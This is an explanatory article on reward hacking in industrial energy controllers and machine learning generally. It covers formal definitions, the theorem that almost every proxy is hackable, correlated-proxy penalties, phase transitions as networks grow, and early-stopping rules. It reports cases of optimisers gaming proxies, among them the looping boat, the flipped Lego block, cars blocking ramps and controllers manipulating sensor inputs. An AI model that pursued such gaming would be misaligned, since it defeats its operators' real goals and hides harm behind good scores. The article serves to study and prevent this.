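# Reward hacking and shortcuts in industrial machine learning, and how to specify objectives that avoid them

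## How industrial energy systems are given objectives

Industrial energy systems turn fuel and electricity into the heat, cooling, steam and power that factories, data centres and large buildings use. Software makes a growing share of the decisions about these systems, such as which machine to start, when to fill a heat store and how much capacity to buy. Much of this software works by optimisation. Its designers write a formula, called an objective function, and the software searches for the decisions that maximise or minimise it. If the formula leaves out something the designers care about, or measures it badly, the best-scoring decisions can be poor ones. Machine learning researchers call it reward hacking when an optimiser improves its score in a way that harms, or fails to serve, its designers' goals.

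The conventional alternative is a set of fixed rules. For example, a hysteresis controller switches a boiler on below one temperature and off above another. Nagy, Henze and colleagues (2023), in *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management*, cite a simulation of a medium-sized office in which a published set of expert rules did about as well as optimising controllers when energy use was the only aim. They expect optimisers to be worth the effort where it helps to plan ahead around changing prices, weather and storage. An engineer can read a rule and see roughly what the plant will do. An engineer who writes an objective function instead defines what counts as good and leaves the software to work out how to achieve it, so everything that matters has to be in the formula or in the limits around it.

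### A factory heat network, in words and as a formula

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, a test site for industrial energy control. A condensing boiler burns gas for heat. Two combined heat and power (CHP) units burn gas to make both heat and electricity, and the factory uses the electricity or sells it to the grid. A heat store lets the operator make heat at one time and use it later.

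An operator might want the energy system to keep the production lines and the building supplied with heat at all times, at 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when only the building needs heating. The operator would also want it to keep costs low, avoid wasting fuel, limit carbon dioxide emissions, and avoid wearing out the CHP units by starting and stopping them frequently.

The simplest way to turn this into mathematics is a linear programme: a problem in which the objective and all the limits are sums of the unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number. Standard software solves such problems quickly even when they are very large. For a network with one boiler, one CHP unit and one store, let bₜ and cₜ be the heat that the boiler and the CHP unit deliver in hour t, sₜ the heat in the store at the start of that hour, dₜ the heat demand and pₜ the electricity price. Take invented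 round numbers: gas costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the boiler turns 90% of its gas into heat, and the CHP unit turns 50% into heat and 30% into electricity. The programme is then

minimise Σₜ ( 6·bₜ/0.9 + 6·cₜ/0.5 − pₜ·0.6·cₜ )

subject to bₜ + cₜ + sₜ − sₜ₊₁ = dₜ in every hour,

with upper limits on bₜ, cₜ and sₜ for the size of each machine and none of them below zero. The sum is the gas bill minus the value of the electricity. The equation requires that the heat produced, plus whatever leaves the store, equals demand. Each limit of this kind is a constraint, which a solution must respect whatever it would gain by breaking it.

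Heat from the boiler costs 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The CHP unit uses 12 cents of gas per kilowatt-hour of heat but also generates 0.6 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so its heat is cheaper than the boiler's when electricity is worth more than about 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. When electricity is worth 15 cents, heat from the CHP unit costs 3 cents, and the optimal plan is to run the unit hard and put the surplus heat in the store.

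This plan is sensible but covers only part of what the operator asked for. Suppose the electricity price alternates hourly between 8 and 10 cents. The cheapest plan then starts the CHP unit every second hour and gains two-thirds of a cent per kilowatt-hour of heat, although the manufacturer of the Darmstadt units specifies a mean running time of at least three hours. The formula has no term for starts or for temperature. It measures heat only in kilowatt-hours, and a large store of lukewarm water can hold many of them but is useless to a process that needs 70 °C. The formula accounts for carbon dioxide only through the price of gas.

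Once engineers notice one of these omissions, they can repair it by adding a constraint, or a penalty that discourages the behaviour without forbidding it. Counting equipment starts requires variables that are either 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer programme and harder to solve. *Experimental validation of mixed-integer Model Predictive Control for energy management* (Fallmann, Stanger and colleagues, 2025) uses this type of formulation in a working food-processing plant.

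The dispatch model becomes an investment model if the sizes of the boiler, the CHP unit and the store are also treated as unknowns and their purchase cost is added to the sum. Electricity markets clear in a similar way. *SustainGym*, by Yeh, Li and colleagues, simulates a market in which an operator takes bids from 33 generators and a battery every five minutes and solves an optimisation that sets the price and each participant's output.

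### Model predictive control

Demand and weather never exactly follow the forecast, so model predictive control (MPC) replans repeatedly. In the procedure Nagy and colleagues describe, the controller estimates the plant's current state from measurements, takes in forecasts, and uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions over a limited period ahead, typically hours to days in buildings. This period, over which the objective counts costs, is called the horizon. The controller applies only the first action, then repeats the calculation at the next time step with new measurements.

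*Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, by Pritoni, Kim and colleagues, reports on four field projects in California, including one on a university campus with a large chiller plant, solar panels and a two-million-gallon tank of chilled water. The campus objective combined energy cost, charges for peak demand and use of the campus's own solar power, with the constraint that there be no noticeable effect on the buildings downstream. In preliminary results based on the researchers' test prices, the controller cut the controlled load by about 80% in the expensive hours and cut cost by about 10%. These figures give very different impressions of the same controller, so a single number reported by a project can mislead.

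At one of the other sites, an office building, staff shut the outside-air dampers during the 2024 wildfires to keep smoke out. The controller's objective was to minimise energy cost while maintaining comfort, and it did not account for smoke, so the researchers added a "smoke mode". Pritoni and colleagues present the episode as evidence of flexibility, since changing an objective is quicker than rewriting a long list of rules, and that seems right. The operators also wanted something that nobody had thought to specify until it was needed.

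### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the explicit plan with trial and error. At each step the software, which the field calls an agent, receives a state (a list of numbers that describe the plant now), picks an action, and gets back a reward, which is one number. The rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

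G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

This total is the discounted return. The Darmstadt controller acts every three minutes, or 480 times a day, so a discount factor of 0.99 would reduce a reward one day away to less than 1% of its original value, while 0.999 would reduce it to 62%. Training is usually divided into episodes, which are periods of operation with a beginning and an end. The Darmstadt episodes lasted seven days, long enough to include the daily and weekly swings in price and demand.

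The state in Darmstadt consists of the storage temperatures, the heat demand, the factory's electricity demand, current energy prices and the condition of each machine. Each of the two CHP units and the boiler can be off or run at one of two settings, and the store can charge, discharge or idle, which makes 81 possible combined actions. The reward is a weighted sum of the monetary costs of gas, electricity and maintenance, and penalties for temperature deviations, for switching machines on and for running a CHP unit too briefly. This is much closer to the operator's words than the linear programme above, although efficiency and carbon dioxide still have no term of their own.

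Over 90 simulated days, the trained agent beat the factory's rule-based controller on total reward (−1345 against −1839) and operating cost (7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour). But the mean running time of the CHP units fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, which increased wear even though the operator had asked for less. The total reward alone would not have shown the extra wear. Lademann and colleagues do not call this result reward hacking, and there is little reason to, since 4.4 hours is within the manufacturer's limit and the weights allowed the trade-off.

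RL also differs from MPC in how it handles constraints. An MPC controller includes them in the optimisation, although errors in its model can still lead to violations. For a basic RL agent, as Nagy and colleagues point out, they are only penalties in the reward. In the cogeneration plant of Yeh and colleagues, for example, the reward is minus the sum of a fuel cost, a cost for changing output and a constraint penalty that depends on electricity and steam demand. The Darmstadt team added safeguards outside the reward. A filter removes actions that would stop a CHP unit within three hours of its start, and the building automation system restores the old rules whenever the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range.

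### Supervised prediction

Both kinds of controller work better with forecasts, which come mostly from supervised learning. *Prospects for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Avery and Young, 2023) distinguishes supervised from reinforcement learning by whether there is a correct answer to learn from. A forecast of tomorrow's solar output can be compared with the actual output a day later, but nobody has the best boiler setting for nine in the morning to hand, so an agent has to learn from the consequences of its actions.

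A supervised model of the factory's heat demand would learn from past hours, each with its inputs (outdoor temperature, weekday, production plan) and a label, the demand that the meters recorded. Its objective function is a loss, a measure of error that training makes small. A common choice is the mean squared error,

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (predictionᵢ − labelᵢ)²

over the N examples. Here too something goes missing. The loss treats a forecast that is 50 kilowatts too high exactly like one that is 50 kilowatts too low. In the heat network, Lademann and colleagues note, only temperatures below the target are a problem, so the operator would much rather have the first error than the second. Supervised models also serve predictive maintenance, where the label may be no more than what a technician entered in a log.

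### True and proxy objectives

In all these cases, the true objective is what the designers or operators want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy objective is the measurable objective that the software optimises instead. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to represent once someone uses it as a target.

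Energy work depends on proxies more than most work does, partly because its aims conflict. Supplying heat that is always hot enough costs more than supplying heat that is usually hot enough. Gas has a price, but security of supply and wear mostly do not, so someone has to choose how to weight them. The Darmstadt team used the behaviour of the existing rule-based controller as its reference. This is defensible, but it carries over whatever priorities were built into the old rules.

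A shortage of sensors is another reason. Water in a heat store settles in layers of different temperature, so three thermometers per store are too few to measure accurately how much heat it holds. The Darmstadt system measures security of supply by the temperature at the top of a buffer tank, a proxy for whether the machines got the heat they needed. Lademann and colleagues note that ordinary factories usually have fewer instruments than theirs.

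Many effects are also delayed. Charging the energy store costs money now and earns it back at the evening price peak if the forecast is correct. Wear takes much longer to become visible, so controllers count starts and running hours to estimate it.

According to Nagy and colleagues, RL often needs several years' worth of data to learn a building control policy, while calibrating an MPC model takes days or weeks' worth. No plant manager will allow years of trial and error on live equipment, so agents train on a simulated plant and optimise the cost that the simulator computes, including its errors.

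### Where such controllers run today

MPC has long been used in chemical plants and refineries, according to Nagy and colleagues. It is only now becoming a product for buildings, and *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (2025) reports that a few controls companies offer it. Pritoni and colleagues attribute the slow uptake to labour, since nearly every installation is custom and needs specialists to design and maintain it.

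Some large sites now use RL. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced in October that several RL agents, trained in a simulator, were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) gives initial savings of 10–15% in steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% in power, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) describes a simulator-trained agent that cut the energy use of supply fans by 20% and water use by 4% in a pilot at one data centre; Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled sites. These are the companies' own figures. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and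 may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

Most research is still done overwhelmingly in simulation. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for heating, ventilation and air conditioning in buildings, and found that 4% focused on field demonstrations. They judged that 71% of the demonstrations they reviewed used test protocols that may give unreliable estimates of performance. The rest showed average cost savings of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, so the benefit looks real where people have measured it properly. There is no comparable count for industrial energy systems, but Lademann and colleagues found very few RL studies that tested outside simulation.

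On the real heat network, the agent ran stably for three days but did worse than the old rules on every aim except carbon dioxide. Heat cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 under the old rules, and the supply temperature deviated from its target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1. Three days from unequal starting conditions is weak evidence, but the same agent had comfortably beaten the rules on cost in simulation.

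## What reward hacking is

Reward hacking is one of several reasons a controller can score well in training and disappoint in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the idea roughly its present form, listing it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper describes an objective function with an "easy" solution that maximises the formula but defeats its purpose. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. If its designers notice that clean offices go with heavy use of bleach, and reward bleach use, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because bleach use tracked cleanliness only as long as the bleach was used for cleaning.

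OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

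Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Specification gaming* collects about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had found a way to earn the reward it was given.

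### A formal definition

These accounts rely on the reader to recognise a hack on sight. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J̃(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

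J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

This example compares three controllers for a factory heat plant, using invented monthly costs in thousands of euros. The proxy return is the negative of the energy bill. The true return also subtracts the factory's costs from cold supply water and machine wear.

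| Controller | Energy bill | Cold water and wear | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: existing rules | 100 | 20 | −100 | −120 |
| B: fills the heat store before price peaks | 90 | 15 | −90 | −105 |
| C: also lets the supply temperature sag at peaks | 80 | 60 | −80 | −140 |

Going from A to B improves both returns. Going from B to C raises the proxy return by 10 but lowers the true return by 35, so the pair of rewards is hackable. An operator who watched only the energy bill would see the same improvement from both changes.

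Under this definition, a proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The definition covers the whole set of policies, whichever optimiser is used, because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through.

A proxy can leave out something the owner values without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, since no combination that scores higher is worth less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much. Their rule of thumb is that omissions are harmless if everything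 omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. Few plant objectives pass that test, because a week of cold water can cost more than any saving on gas.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to environments with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set: a region of policy space with some volume, in which every action probability can move slightly up or down without leaving the region. On such a set, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank all the policies identically. A safe proxy is therefore either constant, and useless, or equivalent to the true reward. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.)

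The set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities, contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it. Mixtures of controllers show why it holds. Suppose an engineer repairs the proxy in the table so that it ranks the controllers correctly, with −80 for B, −90 for A and −100 for C. Another controller picks B with probability 54% or C with probability 46% on its first day, then runs that choice permanently. Its expected proxy return is −89.2, better than A's −90, but its expected true return is −121.1, worse than A's −120. The repaired proxy is therefore hackable too, because A is halfway between the worst controller and the best under the proxy but 57% of the way up under the true reward. Any mismatch in the spacing makes such a mixture possible.

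This argument needs a controller that remembers the result of its coin toss, and many learned policies look only at the current state. Tossing the coin afresh at every step is a different thing: in a corridor it produces dithering, where a single toss produces a walk to one end. For policies of this kind Skalse and colleagues use visit counts, F(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The return is then a plain weighted sum,

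J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a).

Inside an open set of policies, the visit counts can shift slightly in every direction the environment allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which derives the theorem a different way, pictures two arrows at each policy, one in the direction that improves the true return fastest and one in the direction that improves the proxy fastest. Unless the arrows point the same way, some small step improves one return and worsens the other.

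Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even after excluding absurd policies that no competent training run would produce. The theorem still holds for the policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because both sets contain open sets.

For finite sets of policies, however, a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward can be unhackable. If the only policies are A, B and C, a proxy that gives B the top score and ties the other two is unhackable, because it never reverses a true preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof used without stating: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, so in that case such a proxy is not guaranteed to exist.

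A plant manager choosing among a dozen tested rule sets is working with a finite set, which is usually not the case when training a neural network. But the result shows only that some safe proxy exists for a finite set. A particular proxy can still be hackable, as the energy bill is even on the three controllers in the table.

### Too strict to be useful?

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling one hackable barely distinguishes it from the rest. An objective that combines the energy bill with a sensible penalty for cold water is as hackable by this standard as the energy bill alone. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will do good or harm.

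Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. They call the definition "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. One problem is that the definition is symmetric, so a policy with a very low proxy return and a very high true return also counts against the proxy, although an optimiser is unlikely to find it. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size, or weighting them by how likely they are to come up in training. I would not discard the theorem on these grounds, because it shows that a designer cannot assume it is safe to simplify an objective and then optimise it without further checks.

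Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on how people choose proxies in practice. They use a reference policy (their term is "base policy"), which can be the existing way of doing the job. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation coefficient r with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, which sets the threshold for a bad result. They argue that a definition must also exclude cases such as maximising the negative of the true reward, which lowers the true reward but was never a reasonable proxy. The correlation requirement does this.

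In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is minus total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, the two rise and fall together. But when the self-driving cars are optimised for average speed, they block the on-ramps, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

In the heat plant, with the existing rules A as the reference, C is reward hacking and B is not. A fourth controller with a smaller energy bill than B and a true return of −115 would not be reward hacking either, but moving to it from B would make the rewards hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly describes the newer definition as less strict.

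The example also shows how a proxy can look excellent in plant records. If the old rules kept the water hot in nearly every hour, the records would contain almost no hours in which cold water affected total cost. Total cost would therefore follow the energy bill closely, and r would be close to 1.

### Staying close to what is known

The remedy follows from this diagnosis. The link between proxy and true reward was only ever established where the reference policy goes, so Laidlaw and colleagues charge the new policy for going elsewhere. They maximise

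J̃(π) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), with λ = σ̃ √(1 − r²).

Here μ is a policy's occupancy measure, the share of its (discounted) time spent in each combination of state and action, and σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the two occupancy measures differ, and it grows steeply when the new policy often does what the reference policy rarely did. For example, if a plant's hours are classed only as warm or cold and 1% were cold under the old rules, a new controller with 2% cold hours has a √χ² of 0.10, and one with 10% has 0.90. If the old rules never let the water go cold, any cold hours make the penalty infinite. The weight λ shrinks as the correlation improves.

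The formula comes from a lower bound on the true improvement. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ).

The bound holds only for policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. Whenever the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has risen, but optimisation is not guaranteed to find an improvement.

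Penalising a policy only for choosing different actions from a reference policy, as chatbot developers commonly do, can fail to prevent reward hacking. In a simulation of insulin dosing, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A controller that undercharges a heat store slightly every hour could fail in the same way.

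Laidlaw and colleagues tried the method on five simulated tasks, several of which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had studied in 2022 as examples of reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs for three of these tasks; higher is better. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits the political damage they cause. In the glucose task, the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin.

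| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it also recovered about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the pandemic task it recovered only slightly more than 10%, so preventing the collapse did not ensure good performance.

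These figures are also favourable because they use the best penalty strength for each task. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that choosing this strength requires the true reward, which designers do not have in practice. They also found that the trained policies still visited some situations the reference policy had never met, because the network that estimates the divergence was undertrained. Their own method maximises the return under the worst of all reward functions that have correlation r with the proxy. In their tests, it gave better worst-case returns and stayed competitive on the true reward. It still needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one.

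Methods that keep a new controller close to the old one discourage good surprises along with bad ones. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to distinguish reward hacks, such as flipping a Lego block instead of stacking it, from inventions like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished Go experts and proved pivotal. If a controller uses a heat store in a way no operator ever has, that might also be either a hack or an invention. Staying close to the old controller makes most sense where that controller is decent and a bad surprise is expensive.

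### Neighbouring failures

A coding bug is a difference between a program and the formula the programmer meant to write. Reward hacking can happen without one, as in CoastRunners, which added up its points correctly. Not every bug in an objective is reward hacking, either. A sign error that makes a controller maximise the gas bill is only a bug, for the same reason that minus the true reward is not a proxy. Cases where an optimiser finds a bug and uses it are harder to classify. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a memory error in its reward program and uses it to obtain enormous rewards. They count this as reward hacking because, for the agent, the error is simply part of how the environment works. Similarly, a plant's cost routine might record a missing meter reading as zero gas. That would do little harm under the old rules, but a trained controller could settle on a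 switching pattern that makes the meter drop out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". The division still helps in choosing a repair, because a flawed reward needs rewriting, whereas a faulty environment needs a bug fix or an explicit constraint.

Poor learning is easier to distinguish from reward hacking in principle. Amodei and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for objectives that would lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so a better optimiser would not fix it. In practice the two can look identical. Suppose an agent trained with a penalty for every start never switches on the CHP unit. The penalty may be so large that staying idle scores best, in which case the objective is at fault. It is also possible that running the unit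 would score better and the agent never tried it for long enough. Engineers can check by scoring the old rules under the same objective. If the old rules score higher than the agent, the agent has not learned its task. Shortcut learning is a related problem in which a forecasting model relies on a misleading cue, so its measured error is low only on data that share the cue.

In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds a third kind, influencing the people whose feedback trains a learned reward. Skalse and colleagues treat all tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and it is hard to distinguish from other cases. For example,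 a controller whose reward depends on a thermometer at the top of a buffer tank might learn to keep a thin layer of hot water there while the rest of the tank cools. The controller has manipulated an input to its reward, but the thermometer works, the reading is accurate, and an engineer would probably say that the tank needed more sensors.

Misuse differs from reward hacking in that the system does what its owner wants and someone else suffers. It can be hard to say whose objective counts. Suppose a power company trains a bidding agent to maximise profit, and the agent learns to withhold capacity when scarcity raises the price. This is misuse if the directors wanted profit by any means, but reward hacking if they wanted only lawful profit. From the market operator's perspective, the company has gamed the payment rules in either case, since those rules are themselves a proxy for cheap and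 reliable supply. A claim of reward hacking should therefore name the party whose true objective the system failed to serve.

### Whether it takes intent

Both formal definitions compare returns, and neither mentions what a system knows or wants. The older examples do not require a mind either. Amodei and colleagues cite a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the ones that score best, which was supposed to produce a timekeeping circuit but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a testbed for reward hacking, distinguishes reward hacking from strategic deception and argues that imperfect rewards and enough optimisation pressure can produce reward hacking on their own. Awareness matters for other questions, such as whether a system might conceal what it has done.

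A linear programme can therefore qualify, with plans in place of policies, although it learns nothing. In the small heat network with alternating electricity prices, the cheapest plan starts the CHP unit every second hour. If the unit delivers 100 kilowatts of heat, each running hour saves about 67 cents compared with the boiler. If each start also causes two euros' worth of wear, the plan that is best by the formula is worse for the operator than never starting the unit. The geometry is the same as in the theorem. The formula and the true cost are both weighted sums of the decisions, so unless their weights point in the same direction, some permitted change improves one and worsens the other.

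Many engineers would rightly call a term missing from a linear programme's objective a modelling error, because "hacking" suggests cunning and a linear programme has none. The omission is also easier to find there, because engineers can see it in the formula. If they make the same omission when training a neural network, they may not discover it until the machine wears out.

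## Whether stronger optimisers exploit more

The argument that stronger optimisers will do more reward hacking assumes that the proxy objective differs from the true one for some of a system's possible behaviours, and that a better optimiser can reach more of the possible behaviours. A better optimiser is therefore more likely to settle on a behaviour that scores well but gives a poor result. If that is right, a controller that behaves well today could go wrong after an upgrade such as a larger neural network or finer control of a valve, even if its objective stays the same.

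Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable, which supports the premise that the proxy differs from the true objective. The conclusion that stronger optimisers exploit this difference more needs further support, because the difference does harm only if optimisation leads towards it. For example, an energy bill leaves out the noise of a cooling tower, but if the cheapest schedules also happen to be quiet, a better optimiser reduces both the bill and the noise.

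### Agents of different strength, same flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the argument directly. They built four simulated tasks and wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for them. They then trained agents of varying strength on each proxy and scored the agents on the true reward. Three of the tasks are the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused. The fourth is the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river shooting enemies.

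They measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
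| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those, it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. In the traffic task with average speed as the proxy, agents with small networks merged onto the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks parked on the ramp, which Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced. An engineer studying only the smaller networks would have seen no sign of this change.

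Two of the five cases are more debatable. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were visible signs of infection, and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. A public-health official might well prefer that policy, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political cost of early restrictions. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues take the true objective to be that of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. (Laidlaw and colleagues' version has it the other way round, with cost in the proxy.)

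A flawed proxy can be harmless, as in the game Riverraid. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, and both rewards rose.

Pan and colleagues also varied the optimiser's strength in three other ways, each on a single task. Giving the traffic agent finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward, and giving the epidemic agent better information through more testing lowered it slightly. The proxy reward hardly changed in either case, so an operator watching only the proxy would have missed the decline. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The same proxy had done no harm when only the network size varied, so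 a proxy that passes a test of one kind of strength may still fail under another.

Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and true reward in most cases, including cases where reward hacking occurred, so hacking is not limited to proxies that have little to do with the true reward. Of the examples they examined, only average speed in the merging task had a negative correlation.

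Since the drops came without warning, Pan and colleagues asked whether software could detect a bad policy without access to the true reward. They collected 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic tasks. One author had labelled 38 of them problematic and the rest acceptable. Each of three detectors compared a policy's actions with those that a trusted policy, usually a smaller network, would take in the same situations. A detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector on each task scored between 71% and 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so an engineer would not know in advance which one to trust.

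The study shows that a proxy that is tolerable with a weaker optimiser can become harmful with a stronger one. It doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose flawed proxies.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true return can rise and then fall as an optimiser improves a proxy. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside the solid can move straight in the direction that improves the proxy fastest. As long as that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that improves the true return fastest, both returns rise. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face, and the new direction can lower the true return.

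In an invented example, a controller can use part of a heat store for trading on electricity prices and keep part as a reserve for sudden demand. Under the proxy, using the whole store for trading is worth 2 and keeping it all in reserve is worth 1. The true objective reverses these values. At the start, each use takes up 20% of the store and the other 60% is idle.

| Stage | Trading | Reserve | Proxy value | True value |
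|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Store just full | 60% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Best by the proxy | 100% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

While the store has idle capacity, the controller can expand both trading and the reserve, so the wrong weights do little damage. Once the store is full, more trading means less reserve, and the true value falls while the proxy value keeps rising. The final result is still better than the start, so a before-and-after comparison would make the controller look successful.

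This explains why more optimisation tends to be riskier, since each face the path meets forces another turn, and each turn may lower the true return. It also explains why the risk is smaller when the proxy points in nearly the same direction as the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested many small decision problems, including grid mazes and randomly generated ones, with proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to almost unrelated. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. The researchers drew the rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate for objectives that engineers write.

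The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. If the engineer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards, optimisation should stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the gain rate with no faces in the way.

In the heat store, θ is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 60% of the unobstructed rate. Once the store is full, the rate falls to 32%, so the rule stops the controller at the best point on its path. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. It also needs a reliable estimate of θ, because if the value is too small, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule.

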